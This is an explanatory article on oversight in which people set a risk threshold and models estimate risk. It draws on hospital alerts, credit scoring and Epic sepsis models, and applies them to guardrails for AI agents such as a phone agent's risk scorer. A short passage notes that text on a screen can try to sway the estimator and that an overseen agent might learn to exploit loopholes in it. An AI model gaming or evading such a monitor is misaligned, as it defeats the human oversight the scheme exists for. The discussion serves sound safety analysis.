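# Oversight in which humans set the risk threshold and machines estimate the risk

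## How the arrangement works

Many decisions about risk divide into two jobs. A person or public body decides how much risk is acceptable, and a model, called the estimator, supplies the probability of harm in each case, called the risk estimate. The decision depends on whether the risk estimate is above or below the acceptable level, called the threshold. Hospitals and lenders do large parts of their work this way, and AI developers have begun to use the same division to control what AI systems may do.

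### Three cases

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes an early-warning program that Kaiser Permanente, a US health care provider, runs in 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, a statistical model estimates the chance that each adult on an ordinary ward will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or die on the ward, within the next 12 hours. When that chance reaches 8%, a nurse working remotely receives an alert, reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and brings in the physician. At this threshold, the model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

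Lenders use cut-off scores in a similar way. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual for its examiners (the text dates from 2007), defines the cut-off as the point below which a bank extends no credit. In a hypothetical example from VantageScore (2022), a maker of credit scores, a lender tolerates a default rate of 1%. It finds that applicants who score under 730, on a scale from 501 to 990, default more often than that, so it declines them.

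The newest case, *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents that operate a phone on their owner's behalf. A second model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. Actions with low scores go ahead; the system holds back the rest, and a third model recommends whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user. The user sets a budget for harm, say 1%, and a calibration procedure converts it into a cut-off on the score. The formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although Feng and colleagues describe the budget as the share of autonomous actions that turn out harmful. If the agent carries out only half of what it proposes, 2% of the actions it carries out could therefore be harmful within a 1% budget.

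In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for a check of this kind on far more capable systems. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit he helps lead, proposes a predictor built specifically for this check.

### From harm to outcome

The same chain runs through all of these cases, and people make choices at more of its links than the threshold.

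Somebody first has to define the harm, including the period within which it must occur. Kaiser chose transfer or death within 12 hours. Banks define a "bad" account differently, but delinquency of 90 days or more is one of the usual signs, according to the FDIC. A definition can easily omit something that the person who sets the threshold cares about. For example, the filters that developers can switch on around Google's Gemini models block text according to the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of the severity of the harm. Google's *Safety settings* warns that "The robot punched me" might therefore get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up." The filters described in *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for cloud customers, score severity separately.

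Next the estimator turns what is known about the case into a number. Kaiser's model uses data such as laboratory results, vital signs and neurological status. Often the number must still be converted into a probability. The FDIC notes that most credit scores do little more than rank borrowers by risk, and the bank must work out from its own records what default rate each score corresponds to.

Comparing the estimate with the threshold is simple, but the action that follows varies a good deal. An alert at Kaiser gets the patient a nurse's attention. A low credit score ends the application, though some banks send a middle band of scores to a person for review. In each case, an estimate on the other side of the threshold doesn't prompt anyone to look again. Kaiser's threshold catches 49% of deteriorations, so roughly half of the patients who deteriorate do so without an alert.

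The last step is the outcome, which is often unknown. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Modelers have to assume how those people would have behaved, because lending to everyone to improve the model would cost too much. Similarly, when a system blocks a tap on a phone, no one finds out what the tap would have led to.

A hospital can observe what happens to a patient after an alert, but the alert may have changed the outcome. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied an alert at Stanford Hospital that fires at 65 on a 100-point score. They compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Scoring above the threshold lowered the chance of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive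 care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (0.8 to 20.1). If that is right, some patients whom the model flagged correctly did well because of the alert, and a later comparison of alerts with outcomes will count them as false alarms.

### Why people adopt it

The arrangement appeals because it gives each job to whoever does it best. How many false alarms a ward should accept to catch one more collapse depends on what people value, so more data won't settle it. The chance that a given patient will collapse tonight is a question of fact, and a model may well estimate it better than a tired doctor. The FDIC makes this case for lending. It says that scores are fast, cheap and objective, and that properly designed models are usually more reliable than personal judgment, while the bank sets the cut-off according to its appetite for risk. Speed alone can be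 reason enough to use a machine. Staff used to calculate early-warning scores by hand, but nobody could do that every hour for the more than half a million hospital stays in the Kaiser study. Automating a phone would likewise save its owner little work if they had to approve every tap.

The split also lets people move the threshold without rebuilding the model. Google suggests that a developer writing video-game dialogue might allow more content rated as dangerous than other developers would.

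There is some evidence that the program as a whole helps patients. Escobar and colleagues found that patients who reached the alert threshold were less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the program was running (adjusted relative risk 0.84). However, Kaiser introduced the program hospital by hospital, without randomizing patients, and Gallo and colleagues judged the study open to bias. The study also doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the program gave each hospital rapid-response nurses with no other patients.

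However, the two tasks are not fully separate. If a model understates the risk at a certain score, the FDIC warns, the bank will take on many loans that are much riskier than it meant to accept, even though nobody has changed the cut-off.

### Base rates and false alarms

The base rate is the share of all cases that involve the harm. It strongly affects the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that involve the harm.

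*From biomarker discovery to prediction models*, a review of tests for diabetes in pregnancy, gives an example in which 15% of women have the condition, and a test flags 80% of those who have it and clears 80% of those who do not. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 120 of the 150 who have the condition and 170 of the 850 who do not. So 120 of the 290 women flagged have the condition, a positive predictive value of about 41%. If only 1% of women had the condition, the same test would flag 8 of the 10 who have it and 198 of the 990 who do not, and the positive predictive value would fall below 4%.

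*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real alerts. Sepsis arose in 3.3% of all hospital stays and in 14.5% of the stays flagged by the Epic sepsis model. A low figure is not in itself a defect, because anyone who sets the threshold at 8% accepts that about 92 of every hundred patients right at the threshold will not have needed the alert.

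### Ranking well and being right

An estimator can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% should turn out harmful. It discriminates well if it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever probabilities it gives them. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count as half). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

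If two of ten proposed actions would do harm and the threshold is 5%, a *ranking* estimator might give the two harmful actions 4% each and the eight harmless ones 1% each. It orders the actions perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but all ten fall below the threshold, so the harmful ones go through too. A *base-rate* estimator gives every action 20%. It is perfectly calibrated, since two in ten are harmful, but it is useless for choosing among them because a 5% threshold blocks all ten and a 25% threshold blocks none.

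The ranking estimator is easier to fix than the base-rate estimator. With enough past outcomes, people could discover that 4% from the ranking estimator means near-certain harm, and either correct the numbers or lower the cut-off to 2%. No such adjustment would fix the base-rate estimator, because its estimates contain no information about individual cases.

Good ranking is enough when people tune the cut-off against local outcomes. Staff at Stanford did this, choosing a score of 65 because it did best in a validation study on both the share of alerts that were real and the share of deteriorations caught (20% for each). But when the threshold is itself a level of risk, such as 5%, that somebody chose as the most they will accept, the estimates must also be calibrated, so that events given a 5% risk happen about 5% of the time. According to the diabetes review, a poorly calibrated model with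 an AUC of 0.90 can be more misleading than a well-calibrated one with an AUC of 0.75.

### Scoring the estimates

To train or compare estimators, people need a single score that reflects both qualities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, averaged over all cases, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the estimator gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

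Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose the forecaster believes the risk is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while reporting 10% gives 0.25. In general, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the belief and p the report, so it is lowest when the forecaster reports q.

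A scoring rule can easily fail to reward honest estimates. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting zero. Such a rule trains estimators to report moderate risks as zero.

The table adds a third, *coarse* estimator for the same ten actions. It gives 50% to four actions, including both harmful ones, and 0% to the other six. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes the standard breakdown used in the table, in which the score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score for always predicting the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

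| Estimator | Harmful actions (2) | Harmless actions (8) | AUC | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4% each | 1% each | 1 | 0.184 | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.65 |
| Base-rate | 20% each | 20% each | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Coarse | 50% each | two at 50%, six at 0% | 0.875 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.28 |

The coarse estimator does best on both scores, and the perfect ranker does worst, behind an estimator that uses no information about individual cases. With a threshold of 5%, the coarse estimator would stop both harmful actions and raise two false alarms. Something similar happens with real models. In a comparison in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), a decision-tree method ranked cases slightly worse than logistic regression but had a better log score because its calibration was much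 better.

The Brier and log scores treat rare harms differently. If harm occurs after an estimate of 0.1% rather than 1%, the Brier penalty barely increases, from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data.

Designers sometimes give up properness on purpose. CORA trains its risk model on the log score with extra weight on harmful actions so that the model misses fewer of them. With a weight of five, for instance, the model scores best by reporting about 36% when the true risk is 10%. This is a reasonable way to build a cautious ranker, but the output is no longer a probability, so CORA needs a separate calibration step before it can meaningfully apply the user's 1% limit.

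### What counts as a machine

Apart from their role, the risk estimators have little in common. Kaiser uses a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, fitted to 649,418 hospital stays in which 19,153 patients deteriorated. Engineers calculate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances that individual parts fail, usually with few or no accidents to check the result against. CORA uses an adapted vision-language model that reads a screenshot.

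The arithmetic of base rates, calibration and scoring applies in all of these cases, but other lessons from hospitals transfer less well. Gallo and colleagues could reasonably assume that nobody was manipulating the 31 clinical measures behind Stanford's score, and a statistical test found no sign of manipulation. Anyone who can put text on a phone screen, however, can try to influence the model that reads it, so Feng and colleagues designed their system to treat such text as untrusted. Bengio also lists as an open problem that the agent under review might learn to find loopholes in the estimator, which a hospital patient does not do. Hospital evidence therefore mostly shows how inaccurate estimates are when nobody is trying to distort them, which is probably the optimistic case for an AI system that judges other AI systems.

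## What a threshold encodes and how people choose it

Anyone who sets a threshold implicitly decides how bad a harm is relative to the benefit of acting. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it turns out harmless and a loss H if it turns out harmful, while blocking it brings neither. If the risk of harm is p, allowing the action gains (1 − p)B on average and loses pH, so it is worth allowing when p is below B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%.

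The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm H to the benefit B, so the ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. Someone who allows actions up to a risk of 1% is acting as though one harm cancels out the good of 99 harmless actions. Raising the limit to 5% cuts that figure to 19. People who can't say how bad a harm is in the abstract can often tell whether a trade like that seems right.

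### The medical version

Doctors usually apply the threshold the other way round, acting when the risk is above it. In the classic formula from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The formula is equal to H/(B + H), so the two letters have swapped places. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

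Because doctors can also order a test before deciding, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment; above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing; and between the two, the test is worth its risks.

The same reasoning applies when a person can review an AI system's action. With B = 1 and H = 99, the 1% threshold was right only because no reviewer was available. If we add a reviewer who never makes mistakes and costs 0.1 per action, it makes sense to skip the review only when the risk is below about 0.1% (allow the action) or above 90% (block it).

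Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the classic formula does not apply when the estimator predicts the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, as Kaiser's model does. In that case the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5% without any change in anyone's values. Either threshold would double for a patient who thought the side effect was twice as bad as a heart attack.

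A threshold is specific to an action as well as to a model. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived, and the paper warns against using its threshold to limit treatment. A 30% chance of death may well justify closer monitoring but is a poor reason to withdraw life support.

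In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They measure harm as the number of patients in every 100 who die or become severely ill, and put it at 95 when doctors miss a cancer, 15 when they catch it, and 5 when they operate on a benign tumor. Catching a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

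Instead, researchers often pick the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients, which was 31% in this dataset. That choice treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Based on the error rates Wynants and colleagues report, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would, for every 1,000 women, prevent about 140 needless interventions but miss about 40 more cancers. By their weighting of the two errors, the extra missed cancers do more than four times as much harm as the change avoids.

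### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned this reasoning into a way of comparing models. Their measure, net benefit, is the share of patients whom the model correctly flags, minus t/(1 − t) times the share it wrongly flags, where t is the threshold. The threshold therefore determines both whom the model flags and how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed case. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unneeded biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

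Vickers and colleagues illustrate net benefit with a hypothetical group of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. One in ten has an aggressive cancer. A second test flags 40% of the men with aggressive cancer and clears 90% of the others, so among 100 men it finds 4 cancers and raises 9 false alarms. The table shows the net benefit, in cancers found per 100 men, at three thresholds. Doing no biopsies has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

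| Threshold | Unneeded biopsies that cancel out one cancer found | Biopsy men the test flags | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | −12.5 |

A man who would accept a biopsy at a 2% risk of cancer does better to skip the test and have the biopsy, but the test is worth using if his threshold is 10% or 20%. A decision curve compares these options across the range of thresholds a sensible person might choose, which Vickers and colleagues cap at 20% for this biopsy. If one option is best across that range, people can adopt it without agreeing on a threshold, but if the curves cross, they have to agree on how much a missed cancer matters.

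### One action or many

A 1% limit is ambiguous unless it specifies what it covers, such as a single action or a whole series of actions. If each of 25 independent actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Even 1,000 independent actions at 0.01% each give a chance of about 9.5%. To keep the total for 1,000 actions under 1%, each would have to stay below about 0.001%. When the risks share a cause, harms tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one harm but leaves the expected number unchanged.

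The B/(B + H) rule still works for any number of actions if benefits and losses add up. With B = 1 and H = 99, a thousand actions at 0.5% each bring an expected benefit of 995 and an expected loss of 495, so they are worth allowing as a group even though at least one harm is almost certain. The rule fails when losses do not add up, for instance when a single harm would end the whole enterprise. It also misleads a person who says "1%" but means the total risk over a year.

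Older safety rules specify the unit to which a risk limit applies, such as a flight-hour in aviation or a plant-year in nuclear power (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The budget described earlier for the phone agent is a share of proposed actions, so an agent that proposes 200 actions a day could take two harmful actions every day and stay within a 1% budget.

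False alarms also accumulate when a model makes repeated predictions. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model for a children's intensive care unit that makes a new prediction every 30 minutes, so it could raise a false alarm about each child 48 times a day. The model's developers added a 12-hour pause after each alert.

### How bad, and for whom

A single percentage also doesn't show how severe the harm is. If a harmless action has a value of 1, a harm valued at −99 justifies a 1% limit, and one valued at −9,999 justifies a 0.01% limit. A single limit for everything labeled "harm" will be too strict for embarrassing emails or too lax for emptied bank accounts. Koessler and colleagues therefore define a risk threshold by both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

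The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A lender that counts only its own money will leave out what a default does to the borrower. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to value outcomes differently from patients, whose views ultimately matter more. Some regulators take who is exposed into account. US oil and gas facilities, according to Koessler and colleagues, must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are exposed. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate body to set such limits for advanced AI, because the public bears much of the risk that a company accepts.

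### Best estimates and upper bounds

People who agree on a 2% limit can still disagree about which estimate of the risk to compare with it. The derivation above uses averages, which favors comparing the estimator's best estimate. Vickers and colleagues defend this approach with the example of someone hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The person should take the faster route even if the difference is not statistically significant.

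Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a guarantee instead. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data, and one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the average can come out far too low. Taking the highest estimate on the committee avoids that. (In practice they would adjust for how plausible each theory is.)

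Suppose nine of ten members put the risk at 0.2% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The average, about 1.2%, passes a 2% limit, but the upper bound, 10%, fails it. A limit on the upper bound is therefore much stricter than the same limit on the average, by an amount that depends on how far the theories disagree. If someone has already set a low threshold out of caution, applying it to the upper bound may add a second margin of caution.

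### From stated costs to borrowed numbers

Few documented thresholds come from a calculation like the one for ovarian tumors. Wynants and colleagues say that reliable data on costs are rarely available, and that expert bodies disagree even about common decisions. In 2013 two US heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a government task force later chose a higher threshold. For patients who have had a blood clot, many guidelines classify a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3% risk as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated those figures.

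Sometimes people set a threshold without calculating it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alert system with a fixed threshold of 0.72 in its code, which the developers admit they had not derived from anything. At that threshold, the system caught 4.3% of the time windows that preceded a deterioration. The developers replaced it with 0.153, which caught 35.2%, but they chose that value to maximize a standard accuracy score, so it doesn't reflect anyone's view of how bad it is to miss a deterioration either.

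Profit gives a clearer rule for choosing a threshold. The philosopher Charles Peirce originally defined the value of a prediction method as the profit from its correct positive calls minus the loss from its false ones, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*. For a lender, B is the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and H is the loss on a default. If those are $200 and $5,000, the lender breaks even on applicants with a default risk of about 3.8%. The hypothetical lender in VantageScore's example accepts a default risk of at most 1%, which would maximize profit only if a default cost it 99 times what a good loan earns. If its loans became more profitable, the cut-off would rise even if the lender's attitude to defaults stayed the same.

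Other organizations borrow a threshold from someone else. Epic suggests an alert score to hospitals that buy its sepsis model. A borrowed threshold can fail when the new setting differs from the old one. Studies had recommended acting on a common early-warning score when it reached 3 or 4. When *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* applied the score to data from wearable sensors, those two thresholds produced the most false alarms, and the study suggested 5 instead.

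### Thresholds that fix a workload

That suggestion was about how many alarms a ward can handle, and many hospitals consider this from the start. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a procedure in which developers run a model on past data and show clinicians a table of possible thresholds. For each threshold, the table gives the number of alerts, the share that would have been correct, and the share of events they would have caught. The clinicians then choose a threshold based on both accuracy and "operational feasibility".

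The US Department of Veterans Affairs sets its threshold as a share of patients. Every month, its REACH VET program estimates each patient's risk of suicide, and clinicians review the care of those in the top 0.1% and contact them. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, found that the program takes the top 0.1% at each medical facility. In June 2021, this was between 16 and 46 people at each of the seven facilities the auditors examined. The same estimated risk could therefore put a veteran on the list at one facility but not at another. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reported that the department was still using the 0.1% rule in December 2025.

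*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reconstructed the REACH VET scores for five months of 2018. The top 0.1% came to about 6,276 people a month, of whom 0.054% died by suicide within 30 days. Patients outside that group accounted for 98.1% of the suicides. The program may still do some good. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) linked it to fewer documented suicide attempts, though not to fewer deaths.

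Harris and colleagues trace the 0.1% figure to an early study in which the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate. Staff capacity does not seem to have determined it. That rate is a good reason to help those patients first, but it doesn't make the risk just below the threshold acceptable. Harris and colleagues deliberately call everyone else "lower risk" rather than "low risk".

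If every veteran's risk doubled, the list would stay the same length. The same would happen at a company that flags the riskiest 2% of its AI agents' actions because its reviewers can check only 20 of the 1,000 proposed each day. Suppose the twentieth-riskiest action usually carries a 5% risk. If an update doubled every risk, that action would carry 10%, and actions at 9% would go through unchecked, but the reviewers' workload would not change. A fixed 5% threshold would send them more cases, at least until somebody raised it to reduce the number.

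Capacity is still a legitimate consideration. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm does more harm because it delays care for someone who needs it, so a higher threshold can be right. But a threshold chosen this way reflects how much staff time is available, not whether the risk below it is acceptable. Somebody could decide that separately by setting a limit before seeing the scores, then counting the cases above it that staff cannot reach.

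## How estimation errors move the threshold: evidence from medicine

People set a limit on the actual risk, but a computer applies that limit to the estimated risk. If the estimate is wrong, the decision changes at a different level of actual risk, called the effective threshold.

Let c(s) be the true risk at a score of s, meaning the share of cases with that score that turn out harmful. If people set a limit of t on the score, the true risk at that limit is c(t). If the estimator is well calibrated, c(t) equals t and people get the limit they chose. Only errors near the limit matter. For example, an estimator that reports 40% when the true risk is 60% doesn't affect a 1% limit, because the system blocks those cases either way.

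### Two kinds of error

Statisticians often describe miscalibration in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds is called the logit, and the simplest useful model of error is a straight line:

logit(true) = a + b · logit(reported)

The parameter a shifts every estimate in the same direction. The estimates are too extreme when b is below 1 and not extreme enough when b is above 1.

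Suppose the true odds are always three times the reported odds, so a = ln 3 and b = 1. A case reported at 1% then has true odds of 3 to 99, which is a risk of about 2.9%. Someone who set the threshold at 1%, accepting one harm for every 99 harmless actions at the margin, gets one for every 33.

If a = 0 and b = 0.5, the true odds are the square root of the reported odds. This estimator is overconfident, because it puts low risks too low and high risks too high. The square root of 1/99 is about 1/10, so a 1% limit on reported risk is in effect a limit of about 9.1% on true risk. A 50% limit doesn't move, because its odds are 1, and the square root of 1 is 1.

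| Limit on the reported risk | Effective threshold if true odds are tripled | Effective threshold if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

Overconfidence distorts the strictest limits most, and people tend to set those for the worst harms. To get a true limit of 1% from this estimator, they would have to set the limit on its reported risk at about 0.01%. Neither error changes the AUC, so the AUC can't be used to detect them.

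Medical studies often leave out c(t), but most report the positive predictive value, which is the average risk among the patients the model flags. As long as risk rises with the score, patients right at the cut-off have the lowest risk in that group, so the effective threshold, c(t), can't be higher than the positive predictive value.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, described the score as the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of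 6, and many others used 5 or 6, so they had apparently set a risk threshold of about 6%.

In 2021, Singh and his colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, after an alert, the chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay was 12%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the nominal 6%, which covers only six hours.

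Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh traced the gap to the outcome Epic had chosen to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore partly estimating the chance that doctors would treat a patient for sepsis, and it used antibiotics as one of its inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a later evaluation that counted only the predictions made before treatment began. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

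Singh and Epic disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and he didn't think the company had made a mistake in its analysis. But a hospital that chose a 6% limit on the risk of sepsis was applying it to a different quantity, and recalibrating the scores would only have made them better estimates of that quantity.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organizations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far and covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new model ranked patients better than the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with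 0.65 to 0.84.

The researchers then worked out the score at which each health system would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

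If all four had adopted a cut-off of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would have caught more than 60% of theirs. All four had already retrained the model on local data, so retraining alone did not give them a common scale.

The last column is the ceiling on the effective threshold, and at every site it is lower than the score used as the cut-off. A doctor at MetroHealth who read the cut-off of 35 as a 35% risk would overestimate the risk by at least 15 percentage points. MetroHealth's cut-off was also six points higher than Oregon's, yet a smaller share of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If a given score meant the same risk at both sites, the higher cut-off would normally select the riskier group. This suggests that the same score means different risks at the two sites, though it isn't proof, because the mix of scores above the cut-off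 also affects the average risk.

The 60% figure is somewhat generous. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed, a cut-off of 14 would catch about 42% of all cases there.

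### One alert, two risks

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston, using the general model without local retraining. They write that its score is "not an absolute probability". Epic had suggested a cut-off of 25 for an initial evaluation, after which each health system would choose its own. Of the stays flagged at 25, 14.5% involved sepsis, so the effective threshold on the risk per stay was well below the 25% that a reader might infer from the cut-off.

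A nurse who sees an alert also wants to know whether sepsis is coming soon. When Tuttle and colleagues checked individual predictions against the next eight hours, only about 4% of the positive ones were right. That is 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 when they counted by stay. The figures differ because the first reflects the risk of sepsis over a single shift and the second reflects the risk over the whole stay. A hospital that says it accepts "six false alarms per case" needs to specify whether it is counting by shift or by stay.

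The AUC also fell, from 0.86 per stay to 0.62 per prediction, partly because the usual per-stay method overstates the model's performance. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and discards earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had few chances to be wrong about them.

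Wong and colleagues found that the model ranked risk better per prediction, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained it. But the share of correct alerts was just as low, at 3% to 5%, because sepsis rarely begins in any given 12 hours.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their data an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Boston data, the same pause lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early, and the pause then suppresses a later alert that would have been useful. During the pause, no score can trigger an alert, so the patient effectively has no threshold.

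### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which the hospital group had also used to train its copy of the model, and it gave a sepsis rate of 2.9%. The definition used in Medicare's quality reporting gave 1.2%, and the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis nationally gave 2.0%.

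The same score therefore corresponded to quite different risks, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a cut-off of 9 best balanced misses and false alarms. It flagged 21% of encounters, and 11.4% of those had sepsis. Under Medicare's definition there were only 2,366 cases. Even if all of them had been among the roughly 42,000 flagged encounters, 5.6% of those encounters would have had sepsis, about half the share under Sepsis-3. Changing the definition would be enough to halve the effective threshold, even with the same model and cut-off.

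The AUC was higher under Medicare's definition (0.94) than under Sepsis-3 (0.89), but the measured gap between predicted and observed risk was also larger under Medicare's. A hospital that picked its definition by AUC would have picked the one under which the scores were least accurate as probabilities. The model was clearly overconfident at the top of the scale. Dutta and colleagues found no cut-off, however high, at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

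Alerts can also affect whether a patient meets the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, making it more likely that the alert is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

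### The pattern across Epic's models

Sepsis is the best-studied case, but Epic also sells models that predict deterioration, readmission, death and missed appointments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside tests covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, well below Epic's range. The death-prediction index had an AUC of 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89. The deterioration index, at 0.79, roughly matched Epic's 0.80.

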